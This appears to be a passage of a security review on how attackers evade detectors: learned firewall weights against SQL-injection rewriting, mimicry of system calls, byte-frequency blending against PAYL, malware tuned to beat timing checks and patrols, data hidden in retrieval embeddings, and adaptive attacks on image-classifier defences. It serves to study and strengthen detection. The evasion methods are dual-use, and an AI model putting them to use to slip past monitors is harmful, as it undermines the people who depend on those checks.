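Floris and colleagues then discarded the severity points and learned new weights for the same rules. They treated each rule as a yes-or-no signal and fitted a weighted sum to 20,000 training examples from the generated set or 40,000 from the traffic set. In both cases, half the training examples were attacks. One model was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a method that fits weights to separate attacks from harmless requests by a wide margin.

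At level 4, the SVM caught 99.41% of the static attacks from the traffic set, while the hand-set weights caught 75.71%. The extra rules contained useful information that was lost when they were scored by severity. A learned weight can be close to zero, or even negative, for a rule that often matches harmless requests, but a hand-set weight is never below 2.

At level 1, every learning method caught 92.80% of the static attacks in the traffic set, the same as the hand-set points. With so few rules, the available signals limited detection, and no choice of weights could improve it.

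Adaptation still hurt the learned weights. On the generated set at level 4, it reduced the detection rate by 22 percentage points for the hand-set weights and by 24 for the SVM. The SVM still detected more attacks, but only because its detection rate was higher before adaptation. On the traffic set, the hand-set weights lost 45 points and the SVM lost 29, which left the SVM catching only 70.66% of adapted attacks.

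Tests on static attacks didn't show how much the choice of learning method mattered. On the traffic set at level 4, logistic regression, another standard way to fit a weighted sum, caught 99.46% of static attacks, almost exactly the same as the SVM. Against adapted attacks it caught 87.61%, 17 points more than the SVM.

Demetrio and colleagues had already shown that learning alone is not enough to stop attackers who adapt. Their attack tool, WAF-A-MoLE, got past every learned firewall they tried, including one that had classified 99.85% of queries correctly in tests without an attacker.

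### Why it helps to spread the weight

One way to make a weighted sum harder to evade is to stop it from relying heavily on a few signals. If an attacker removes k signals, the score falls by the sum of their weights, and that sum cannot be more than k times the largest weight in the detector:

score before − score after ≤ k × w_max

To get below the threshold T, the attacker has to lower the score by more than the margin, which is score − T. So the number of removals must satisfy

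k > (score − T) / w_max

The attacker has to remove more signals when the largest weight is smaller. If the total number of points is fixed, the largest weight is smallest when all the weights are equal.

The toy detector has weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2 and a threshold of 7. Removing signals A and B from the full attack leaves a score of 5, which passes. If each of the four signals were worth 3.5 points instead, the full attack would still score 14, but removing any two signals would leave 7, which the detector blocks, so the attacker would have to remove three.

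With equal weights, the detector just counts signals, so it also blocks B with D and C with D. If harmless inputs often contain those pairs, false alarms go up. The number of removals also doesn't measure the attacker's effort. Under the removal costs used earlier, the lowest-cost evasion is the same for the original and equal-weight detectors: removing B, C and D, at a cost of 4.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) used this inequality to design a detector in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* They credit work from 2009 and 2010 that had already spread weights out, for example by averaging many classifiers. Their contribution was to derive the idea of spreading weights out from a limit on how far each change can move the score. They applied it to DREBIN, the Android malware detector, by training an SVM with a fixed upper and lower limit on every weight.

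In the simulation, the attacker knew the detector completely and could add any feature to the app or remove features of its compiled code. At a 1% false alarm rate, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, while the detector with limited weights fell that far only after fifteen. The largest weight was about 0.5 in the limited detector and about 2.5 in the ordinary one. Without an attack, the limits lowered detection only slightly.

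Demontis and colleagues changed lists of features without building working apps. When Pierazzi and colleagues later built them, their attack evaded both the ordinary detector and the one with limited weights. Limiting the weights also reduced detection more in their tests. Of 5,952 undisguised malicious apps, the ordinary detector caught 5,330 (90%) and the one with limited weights caught 4,108 (69%), each at its default threshold.

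Demontis and colleagues point out that after enough changes, a malicious app can have nearly the same features as a harmless one. The two then get nearly the same score under any weights, and only signals that are harder for an attacker to change would help.

### Bounded weights and adversarial training on the firewall

Floris and colleagues tried the same kind of limit on the firewall rules' weights. They show that it follows from training against a simple hypothetical attacker who can switch any λ rules on or off. This attacker can change the score by at most λ times the largest weight. Training against the attacker therefore amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the largest weight, and capping every weight has the same effect.

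They also used adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model and adds the successful disguised attacks to the training data. They ran WAF-A-MoLE against the model on 5,000 training attacks from each dataset, labelled the results as attacks, and refitted the weights. Unlike the cap, this prepares the model for edits that a real attacker can make, including edits that affect several rules at once.

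The next table compares the weights at level 4, where all 62 rules are available. The ordinary and adversarially trained models are the same type of SVM.

| Weights | Generated set, static | Generated set, adapted | Traffic set, static | Traffic set, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 61.00% | 39.12% | 75.71% | 30.85% |
| Learned, ordinary | 86.80% | 62.95% | 99.41% | 70.66% |
| Learned, capped | 82.58% | 58.68% | 99.50% | 98.26% |
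| Learned, adversarially trained | 85.25% | 81.40% | 99.26% | 92.86% |
| Learned, capped and adversarially trained | 84.15% | 81.84% | 99.65% | 98.41% |

On the traffic set, capping the weights raised detection of adapted attacks from 70.66% to 98.26%, and adversarial training added almost nothing to that. On the generated set, capping the weights slightly lowered detection of adapted attacks, and detection exceeded 80% only with adversarial training.

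The cap helped on the generated set at lower levels. At level 2, capped weights caught 76.71% of adapted attacks, compared with 59.90% for ordinary weights. This advantage disappeared at levels 3 and 4, which added more rules. Floris and colleagues suggest that the attack may have exploited those extra rules by removing patterns that had seemed important during training. The inequality allows for this because it limits how far each rule can move the score but not how many rules a single edit can affect, so a low cap gives little protection against an edit that stops six rules from firing.

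Even weights alone do not help much. The hand-set weights range only from 2 to 5, yet they did worst of all because they leave only a small margin between a typical attack's score and the threshold. Noisy rules raise the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 1%, so an attacker needs to shed only a few points to get below it. Learned weights can widen the margin by reducing the influence of noisy rules, and capping those weights then makes the margin harder for an attacker to use up.

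Using fewer rules did not make the firewall easier to evade, although Demontis and colleagues had expected it to. On the generated set, a version of logistic regression that used 29 of the 62 rules caught 60.62% of adapted attacks, while a version that used 50 caught 58.37%. The version with fewer rules also did slightly better on the traffic set. Many of the rules probably overlap, so an edit that stops one from firing often stops similar rules too.

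According to the abstract, the new method detects up to 30% more attacks and is up to 85% more robust. Both figures are relative gains and match the results for a random forest on the generated set. The forest caught 87.00% of static attacks, compared with 66.82% for the best hand-set level. After adversarial training, it caught 84.90% of adapted attacks, compared with 45.86%. The gains are about 20 and 39 percentage points.

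### What adversarial training changed

To find out why adversarial training worked, Floris and colleagues compared how often each rule matched the original attacks and the disguised ones in the generated set. More than a third of the rules matched the disguised attacks less often. Others matched both equally often, and some matched only the disguised attacks, because the edits left traces that those rules detect.

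The ordinary SVM had put most of its positive weight on rules that the disguise could keep from firing. After adversarial training, the SVM relied more on rules that the disguise did not affect or had triggered by accident. But some of the rules that the attacker could keep from firing now had negative weights, which left the search program a way to lower the score.

Weight on a rule that the attacker cannot avoid triggering should remain useful against other attackers who need the same pattern. Weight on the accidental traces is less reliable, because they result from the edits this particular program makes, and an attacker who used other edits might not leave them.

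The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement depends on those traces, because WAF-A-MoLE produced both the training attacks and the test attacks. Floris and colleagues reran it from scratch against every retrained model, so the test attacks were new and aimed at the new weights. They say this keeps the evaluation unbiased. It does rule out simple memorisation of the training examples, but the attacker still had the same seven kinds of edit that the defender had prepared for. A harder test would use kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. The 98.41% therefore shows good resistance to this program, but resistance may be lower against a person as patient as the 2011 winners.

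Other studies give some reason for caution about unfamiliar edits. The learned detector in *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) scored 99.81% on ordinary tests and 99.77% against a standard mathematical attack on its inputs. When the researchers rewrote the text of the queries, the detector withstood most kinds of rewriting, but one simple kind got past it.

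In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026) found a case where hand-written rules did much better than learned firewalls. They had language models write SQL injections and ran 2.2 million tests against ten firewalls. Their new attack methods got past ModSecurity and Coraza, at levels 1 to 3, no more than 5.70% of the time. The best of them got past two learned firewalls, WAF-Brain and CNN-WAF, 92.49% and 80.48% of the time, respectively.

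This contradicts the results of Floris and colleagues less than it seems to. WAF-Brain is a neural network that reads a query a few characters at a time, so it differs from the Core Rule Set in its signals as well as its weights. Bypass rates also don't count the harmless requests each firewall blocks, so a firewall can look strong simply because it blocks a lot. But the bypass rates are still evidence against any general claim that learned firewalls are harder to evade than hand-weighted ones. The evidence for learned weights comes from experiments that applied them to rules written by experts.

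### What learned weights would cost an operator

A site could adopt the learned weights without much new software, and more easily than it could adopt a random forest. Floris and colleagues note that an operator can replace the severity points in the existing rules with the learned weights and still see which rules matched and how much each added to the score.

The false alarm rate is a bigger obstacle. Blocking one harmless request in a hundred is a lot for a working website. Cujbă and colleagues say that even a rate of 0.1% means thousands of wrongly blocked requests an hour on a busy site, and that false alarms often lead operators to stop blocking and only record what the rules find. At 0.1%, Floris and colleagues' test sets would allow only two false alarms in the generated set and five in the traffic set, too few to measure detection reliably.

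Learned weights also need examples of a site's own traffic, and they may not suit another site. Floris and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so their results do not show how well the weights transfer. Cujbă and colleagues tested transfer for a neural network, which wrongly blocked 0.03% of harmless requests from the dataset it was trained on, but 87.93% and 77.74% of those from two others. A weighted sum of expert rules may well transfer better, since the rules stay the same from site to site. Even so, an operator would need to check the weights on local traffic before using them to block requests.

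## Intrusion and malware detectors whose signals can be imitated

The Core Rule Set looks for patterns found in known attacks, an approach called signature detection. An anomaly detector instead records how a program or network behaves when nobody is attacking it, and raises an alarm when later behaviour differs too much from that record. This lets it catch attacks that nobody has seen before.

Rewriting attacks got them past the firewall's patterns, but it is less likely to work on an anomaly detector, because a rewritten attack usually still looks abnormal. However, every anomaly detector measures only certain signals, such as the order of a program's requests or the mix of characters in a message. If those signals stay fixed, an attacker can study them and imitate normal behaviour on those alone.

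### Hiding an attack among ordinary system calls

Programs make system calls to ask the operating system to open files, send data and so on. In the 1990s, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues built a detector that watched the order of these calls. During training it recorded every run of six consecutive calls that a program made. Afterwards it counted the runs that were not in the record, and raised an alarm if there were too many, for example seven. In effect, each unfamiliar run was a signal with a weight of 1.

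In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) tested pH, a descendant of this detector that also slows a program down as unfamiliar runs build up. They trained it on a file-transfer server that handled hundreds of large downloads over two days, and confirmed that it caught a published attack on that server. Then they looked for a version of the attack that would produce no unfamiliar runs.

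They treated this as a question about two sets. A contains every sequence of calls that the detector accepts, and M contains every sequence that achieves the attacker's aim. An undetectable attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

M, the set of system call sequences that still carry out the attack, turned out to be very large. The detector checked the name of each call but not its arguments or whether it succeeded, so an attacker could pad the attack with calls that had no effect. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could serve as padding. Their program could search for an overlap between M and the sequences the detector accepted in less than a second.

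Wagner and Soto's first search found no version of the attack that the detector would accept, because the attack used three system calls that no accepted sequence could include. The attacker could do without all three. One created a directory, and an existing directory would work just as well. The other two only gave the attacker an interactive command prompt, so Wagner and Soto replaced the prompt with a fixed action that would give lasting administrator access. Their next search found an accepted sequence of more than 130 calls, of which eight did the attacker's work and the rest made the sequence look like the server's normal activity. Because the sequence contained no unfamiliar runs of calls, its score was zero, and no choice of weights or threshold would have caught it.

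Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against a stricter detector related to pH, but never built the sequence into a working attack or ran it on a protected machine. They also tried only one attack on one server program, and assumed that the attacker could take control of the program without making any unusual calls. Their result shows that the detector had a serious blind spot, but not how many real attacks could exploit it. They recommended that detectors also check call arguments and which calls fail, and that the record of normal behaviour be as small and precise as possible, all of which would make A smaller.

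### Matching the statistics of network traffic

The PAYL detector looked for attacks in the contents of network packets, the small units in which computers send data. It learned how often each of the 256 possible byte values appears in normal packets of a given length. To score a new packet, it took the gap between each byte value's frequency and its usual frequency, divided that gap by how much the frequency normally varies, and added up the results. The score is another weighted sum, with weights learned from traffic.

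In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues tested PAYL with an attack on a Windows media server. They had 15 days of web traffic from their department and trained PAYL on the first 14 days, more than four million packets. They assumed that the attacker already controlled a machine that exchanged traffic with the target, and so could observe normal packets. They also assumed that the attacker knew how PAYL worked, but not its exact threshold.

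The researchers first disguised the attack with existing tools that make each copy look different. Every copy still scored high enough for PAYL to catch it, even at a threshold that flagged only one normal packet in 10,000.

A blending attack instead re-encodes the malicious code so that its bytes occur about as often as they do in normal traffic, and fills the remaining space with padding that improves the match. The packet also has to carry the means of decoding itself. Fogla and colleagues worked out how much padding a perfect match requires. If L is the length of the encoded attack and δ is the largest ratio between any byte's frequency in the attack and its frequency in normal traffic, then

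shortest matching length = δ × L

If one byte value makes up 6% of the encoded attack but 2% of normal traffic, for example, the attacker has to pad the attack to three times its length. The attacker can choose an encoding that needs less padding, or spread the attack over several packets to leave more room for it.

The attacker needed only 8 to 14 normal packets to build a useful imitation of PAYL's profile. With 730-byte packets, the attack needed two packets to stay under the threshold at which PAYL flagged one normal packet in 10,000. When the threshold was lowered until PAYL flagged one normal packet in ten, far more than any operator could tolerate, the attack needed five.

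A second version of PAYL measured pairs of neighbouring bytes, which partly captures their order. Fogla and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one-for-one encoding against this version is NP-complete, but an approximate encoding was good enough. The attacker needed 18 to 40 packets to learn the profile. The second version gave higher scores to both attacks and normal packets, so it needed a higher threshold and was only marginally better at detecting attacks. Measuring the same kind of signal in more detail helped little because the attacker could still shape it.

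### Malware that adapts to a behavioural detector

More recent detectors combine several kinds of behavioural signal, and attackers can now train software to look for ways to evade them. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built both a detector and malware, and set them against each other on a closed network of virtual machines. The malware learned when to act and how to respond to signs of a defence. In one test, four security products running on the same machine as the malware, including Microsoft Defender, failed to detect it as it stole a file, set itself up to survive a restart and communicated with its operator.

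Luo's own detector has several layers. A small language model learns which events are normal on a machine, using features such as the program's name, its parent program and the time since the last event. Another layer compares behaviour with learned examples of known attacks, and another checks the timing of each program's actions. Hand-written rules, with severities of 3 or 5, detect patterns such as a disguised program contacting its operator. The detector ranks the alerts from all the layers in a fixed order and reports only the highest. It doesn't add them up, so weak signals can't combine into a strong one as they can in the toy detector.

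The main result is a detection rate of 93%, which is the share of the malware's events that the detector flagged. Luo pairs it with a false alarm rate of 3.84%, measured on new machines after 20 minutes of calibration. The test that switched off one layer at a time gives a much less favourable picture:

| Layers in use | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0% | 24.7% |
| All except the hand-written rules | 93.0% | 24.7% |
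| All except known-attack examples | 90.1% | 11.7% |
| All except timing | 73.9% | 21.5% |
| Timing only | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Model of normal events only | 0.4% | 2.4% |

The full system flagged almost a quarter of harmless events. The hand-written rules made no difference, which Luo attributes to the malware not doing anything the rules look for during the measurement. The rules did catch every pattern in a separate set of synthetic tests. The system relied mostly on timing to detect malware, so the result depends heavily on whether malware can change its timing.

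The timing check uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between a program's actions divided by the average gap. A program that acts exactly every ten seconds scores 0. Harmless programs tend to work in bursts separated by long pauses, and 95% of them scored above 1.5, which Luo set as the threshold. The malware scored 0.31. Luo originally argued that this regularity was inherent in pursuing a goal, and that malware could score above 1.5 only by becoming too slow to respond.

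Luo then tested this argument with a fixed set of 24 reconnaissance commands. The average gap stayed at 7.5 seconds, and only the spread changed. The timing check caught the activity at the two narrower spreads, with coefficients of 0.66 and 1.42, but missed it at the two wider ones, with coefficients of 1.52 and 1.96. The evasion did not slow the attacker down. Luo accepts that this refutes the original argument, but later in the same report still describes the timing limit as a kind of physical law.

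The commands themselves remained slightly unusual. The model of normal events flagged about 9% of the events in these tests, compared with 2.7% of harmless ones. That is too small a difference to judge any single event by, but it becomes clear over many. Out of roughly 350 events, about 32 were unusual, where normal activity would have produced 9 or 10. Luo gives a formula for the number of events that such a count needs:

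N = (z₁ + z₂)² × q(1 − q) / d²

Here q is the normal share of unusual events, 0.027, and d is the amount by which the attacker exceeds it, 0.063. The two z values come from the standard normal distribution and set the test's reliability. For a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, they are 4.75 and 1.28, which makes N about 240. If the attacker chose commands that halved d, the detector would need about 960 events. An attacker who finishes before the detector has seen enough events escapes detection, as does one who works too slowly for that many to fall within a detector's fixed time window.

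In the last part of the study, Luo ran different versions of the malware on the test machines. Every 90 seconds, a patrol looked for regular timing and killed any malware it found. A separate sweep searched for the malware's files. None of the nine versions in an early round survived. Luo then allowed the malware to pause for longer and to store its files in an ordinary folder instead of a hidden one. Of the eight versions in the next round, one with both changes survived all three of its ten-minute runs undetected. It completed 10 tasks, compared with 13 for the unmodified version.

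Luo's claim that blind selection discovered the escape routes predicted by theory seems too strong, since Luo had just made those two traits adjustable and the winner was one of only eight candidates. The survivor also faced only one file sweep, which deleted its files but left the program running. Luo proposes a second sweep a minute later to catch such programs. The round does show that two small changes were enough to defeat patrols and a sweep that had killed every earlier version.

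### Tampering that leaves the statistics alone

An attacker may not need to imitate anything if the attack barely changes the statistics that the detector measures. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) studies this in the databases that many companies use to let language models search their documents. The database stores each passage as an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. An insider who can add documents could hide stolen data in small changes to these numbers and recover it later from a backup.

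Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on clean embeddings, including a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data without seeing any attacks. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a tampered embedding as more abnormal than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors did well when the insider hid data by adding random noise, rescaling the numbers or shifting them all by a fixed amount. They scored at least 0.85 on any such change that noticeably altered an embedding's direction, and 1 on some.

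Rotating all the embeddings slightly in the same way preserves the angles and distances between them and barely changes the distribution of values in each dimension. The detectors did no better than guessing at spotting these small rotations on every combination of embedding model and document collection that Wanger tried, which together covered more than 26,000 passages. But an insider who wanted to hide more data had to rotate the embeddings in more ways, which made the rotations easier to detect. The one-class detector scored about 0.92 with 256 bytes hidden and at least 0.99 with 512 bytes.

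Wanger also tested an attacker who knew the detectors and shaped the changes to evade them. Wanger concludes from this and the other tests that statistical detection is a useful first filter but that nobody should rely on it to guarantee that embeddings are intact.

### By-products and necessities

All these attackers could change the signals without breaking their attacks, because the signals were by-products of how they happened to work. A necessary signal comes from something the attack cannot work without, such as the conserved features in malicious PDF files.

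Malware authors often hide their files, so the hidden folder in Luo's experiment is good evidence of malware when the attacker hasn't adapted. But the malware runs equally well from an ordinary folder, and once the attacker moves it there, the signal no longer helps detect it.

Wanger's proposed defence relies on a signal that an attacker cannot avoid producing. When the system creates an embedding, it also cryptographically signs the exact numbers. Hiding data in the embedding afterwards changes those numbers, and any change, even a small rotation, makes the signature check fail. This works even if the attacker knows everything about the check except the secret signing key. However, it protects only embeddings that were clean when the system signed them. The insider in Wanger's main scenario can write to the system that produces the embeddings, so the signing has to happen before that person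 can touch them.

A necessary signal is useful only if it is also rare in harmless activity. Wagner and Soto's attack had to open a file and write to it, which a file-transfer server does routinely. Similarly, Fogla and colleagues note that some parts of a network attack must appear in every copy, but if those parts are short and also occur in normal traffic, a rule that blocks them will block too much harmless traffic. They suggest that detectors that look for executable code in network traffic might still catch a blended attack, since the attack has to deliver such code to work. This takes more computing time than counting bytes, which matters on a fast network.

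Designers can also easily mistake a by-product of an attack for something the attack needs. Luo had a plausible reason to think that malware needed regular timing, and the malware's behaviour fitted this until someone deliberately varied the gaps. As the firewall experiment showed, tests on static attacks cannot determine whether an attack needs a particular feature.

### Rare attacks and results from the laboratory

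In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators used so few of the many network anomaly detectors that researchers had published. Part of their answer is that machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to recognise things it has not seen. That would require a nearly complete model of normal activity, and network traffic varies too much to build one, even within one organisation. Unusual events are also often harmless, so somebody has to work out what each alarm means.

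Sommer and Paxson also stressed that mistakes cost more here than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. False alarms are a particular problem because attacks are rare. If p is the share of events that are malicious, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

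pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a company's servers produce a million events a day, ten of them malicious. With Luo's headline detection rate of 93% and false alarm rate of 3.84%, the detector would flag about nine of the ten, along with roughly 38,400 harmless events. Only about one alarm in 4,100 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave a thousand false alarms a day, or more than a hundred for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be below one in 100,000. Raising the detection rate to 100% would help only slightly, adding less than one real alarm a day.

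Operators can reduce the load by grouping related alarms or by raising the threshold, though a higher threshold also makes imitation easier.

Luo's results also show that a detector can raise many false alarms outside the setting where it was trained. A version trained on one physical machine wrongly flagged 92% of harmless events on virtual machines. A related network detector, trained on artificial traffic, flagged all the harmless traffic on a real device until Luo retrained it there. In Luo's main collection of harmless activity, 95% of events related to one remote-login program, although later tests on machines with more varied simulated work gave few false alarms.

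The hardest test used OpTC, a public record of activity on 500 Windows machines that includes three days of staged attacks. Luo trained the detector on harmless activity from a week earlier. It raised no false alarms on harmless events from the same period as the training data.

| Day of attacks | Detection rate on the two targets | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 82% and 82% | 23% and 24% |
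| Second | 65% and 87% | 8% and 7% |
| Third | 42% and 23% | 5% and 5% |

Luo attributes the falling detection rate to the attackers behaving increasingly like ordinary users, which fits the design of the exercise. But the false alarm rate fell too, so the detector may have been flagging less activity of every kind by the third day. False alarms were highest on the first day, the closest of the three to the training data, although Luo says they were highest on the furthest. Something other than the passage of time must have made harmless activity on the first day look so unusual.

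## How to test a detector against an attacker who knows it

Luo's timing check looked sound until Luo deliberately varied the malware's timing. Dozens of defences for image classifiers have failed in the same way, and the modern rules for testing a detector grew largely out of those failures. The defences were meant to stop adversarial images, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. By 2017 nobody had built a classifier that reliably got such pictures right, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead.

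Like a web firewall, many of these detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The attacker tries to keep distortion small, where distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph by 1/255 gives a distortion of about 0.22, which nobody would notice.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

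Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists, so it does not adapt its attacks to it. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's fitted parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has to practise on a substitute trained on other data. Running the zero-knowledge test first and the perfect-knowledge test second can save work, because a detector that fails the first needs no further testing, and one that passes the second does not need the limited-knowledge test.

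When there is no detector, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

distortion² + c × ℓ(x′)

where ℓ(x′) measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong label that the attacker wants. The constant c sets how much this matters compared with distortion. If c is too small, the best solution leaves the label correct, and if it is too large, the image changes more than it needs to. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the total, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

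To evade a detector as well, the attacker adds its score to the objective. One detector measured how unusual an image looked to the classifier's last hidden layer. Against it, Carlini and Wagner added a term of the form

ℓ₂(x′) = max(score(x′) − allowed score, 0)

This term is zero once the score is low enough, so the attacker doesn't add distortion to make the image look more normal than necessary. Against several other detectors, the attacker treated "adversarial" as one more label to avoid.

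The table gives results for four of the defences. The last two columns show the average distortion the attacker needed with perfect knowledge.

| Defence | Images | Static attacks stopped | Distortion without the defence | Distortion with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" label | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Photographs | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
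| Repeated runs with random parts of the classifier switched off | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | Digits | 80% | 2.05 | No increase |

Of the ten detectors, five made evasion no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Even the static results depended on the attack. The network that reads inner layers caught 99% of images made with simple methods, but only 81% of those made with a stronger method (the figure in the table), with a false alarm rate too high for practical use.

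Keeping the parameters secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute for the extra-label defence on half of the data and used it to attack a version trained on the other half. The attack worked 98% of the time, at a distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same attack on an unprotected classifier.

The most effective defence was to switch off random parts of the classifier. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They investigated the failure instead of reporting it as evidence of robustness, and found that the detector's score varied on a different scale from the rest of the objective, so no value of c suited both. They then searched for images that fooled a sample of fixed versions of the classifier all at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs, this attack needed about five times the usual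 distortion, but the changes were still invisible.

Another detector flagged altered digits by their unusual values in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced these values to the borders of the images. Border pixels in MNIST are nearly always exactly zero, and the attack program had changed them slightly. The difference disappeared in photographs, which have no such border. The signal came from the attack program and the data set, and an attacker could avoid it by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

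### Combining weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences could make a strong one by attacking three combinations with full knowledge of each.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy on an even mix of harmless images and static attacks. The specialist ensemble combines a general classifier with specialists that each handle only some of the labels, and flags an image if their combined confidence is low. For the last combination, He and colleagues took three detectors that different groups had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them raised an alarm.

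| Combination | Images | Compared with | Distortion for the comparison | Distortion for the combination | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | Fewer colours alone | 3.86 | 4.76 | +23% |
| Feature squeezing | Photographs | Fewer colours alone | 0.945 | 0.601 | −36% |
| Specialist ensemble | Digits | One ordinary classifier | 3.65 | 3.87 | +6% |
| Three separate detectors | Photographs | No detector | 0.11 | 0.18 | about +60% |

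The 60% increase is the largest in the table, but it is relative to having no detector, and a distortion of 0.18 is less than one brightness step per pixel value. The distortion was so small partly because images made to evade one detector often evaded another. Images made to evade the detector that reads inner layers also got past the other two 51% and 92% of the time.

The fall of 36% cannot be a real effect. An image passes feature squeezing only if the classifier gives similar results for all three copies, so an image that beats the combination will nearly always beat colour reduction too. The true minimum for colour reduction alone must therefore be at most about 0.6, and the search that found 0.945 missed better solutions. Distortion figures like these are only upper limits on what an attacker needs, so a poor search makes a defence look stronger than it is.

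### Defences that only hid the gradient

If a defence rounds pixel values, most small changes to an image have no effect, so the gradient is zero and a search that follows the gradient has no direction to take. Images that would fool the classifier still exist, but this search won't find them.

The toy detector with decision feedback poses the same difficulty, because it still blocks the full attack when the attacker removes any one signal. A tester who stopped after those four attempts would report a perfect detection rate for a detector that is easy to evade.

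*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on hiding the gradient. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

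Their methods were fairly simple. If a defence processed the image in a way that had no useful gradient, they ran that step normally but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Often they could compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. If a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. If a defence involved a computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem in different variables.

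One of the seven defences recoded each pixel's brightness as a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined this with adversarial training and measured a robust accuracy of 80%, meaning that the classifier still labelled 80% of attacked images correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the recoding kept 47% in their tests, so the recoding had made the classifier easier to fool. The designers' own results had given reason to doubt the 80% figure, which came from an attack with full access to the model. Images prepared against a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well.

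The two defences that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either one below the claimed figure.

### Thirteen defences that had claimed adaptive tests

Designers did respond to these studies. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defences and got around every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail in general, but they chose them before knowing whether the attacks would succeed.

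One of the thirteen was a detector that added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores for each label shifted. Existing attack programs usually produced images that only just fooled the classifier, so noise could undo the error, or images about which the classifier was abnormally confident. The detector picked up both, and its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attack image until the classifier gave it the same scores as an ordinary picture of something else. The detection rate fell to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, it fell to zero, below the detector's false alarm rate.

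Other designers stopped their attacks too early. One defence deliberately destroyed the gradient, and its designers tested it with attacks of only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues cut its claimed robust accuracy from 50% to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step. Another defence was random enough to mislabel 5% to 10% of unaltered images, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence mislabelled it.

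None of this needed new techniques. Designers had often tested their defences with an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the particular defence.

### Image defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to automate part of the work. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a set of attacks with no settings to adjust, as the standard tool of the main public benchmark for robust image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of one gradient search, another looks for the nearest boundary between labels, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the classifier's scores. Running all four guards against some weak tests, but AutoAttack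 is still static, because nobody has adapted it to the defence being tested.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how testing with AutoAttack can overstate a defence's robustness. The defence gives every label a dummy twin and trains the classifier to put altered pictures of a cat under "dummy cat", which it then counts as "cat". AutoAttack pushes a picture away from the true label only, so the picture usually ends up under the dummy and is still classified correctly. The defence's robust accuracy was 58.61% against AutoAttack, but fell to 29.52% when Yu and colleagues pushed pictures away from both labels at once.

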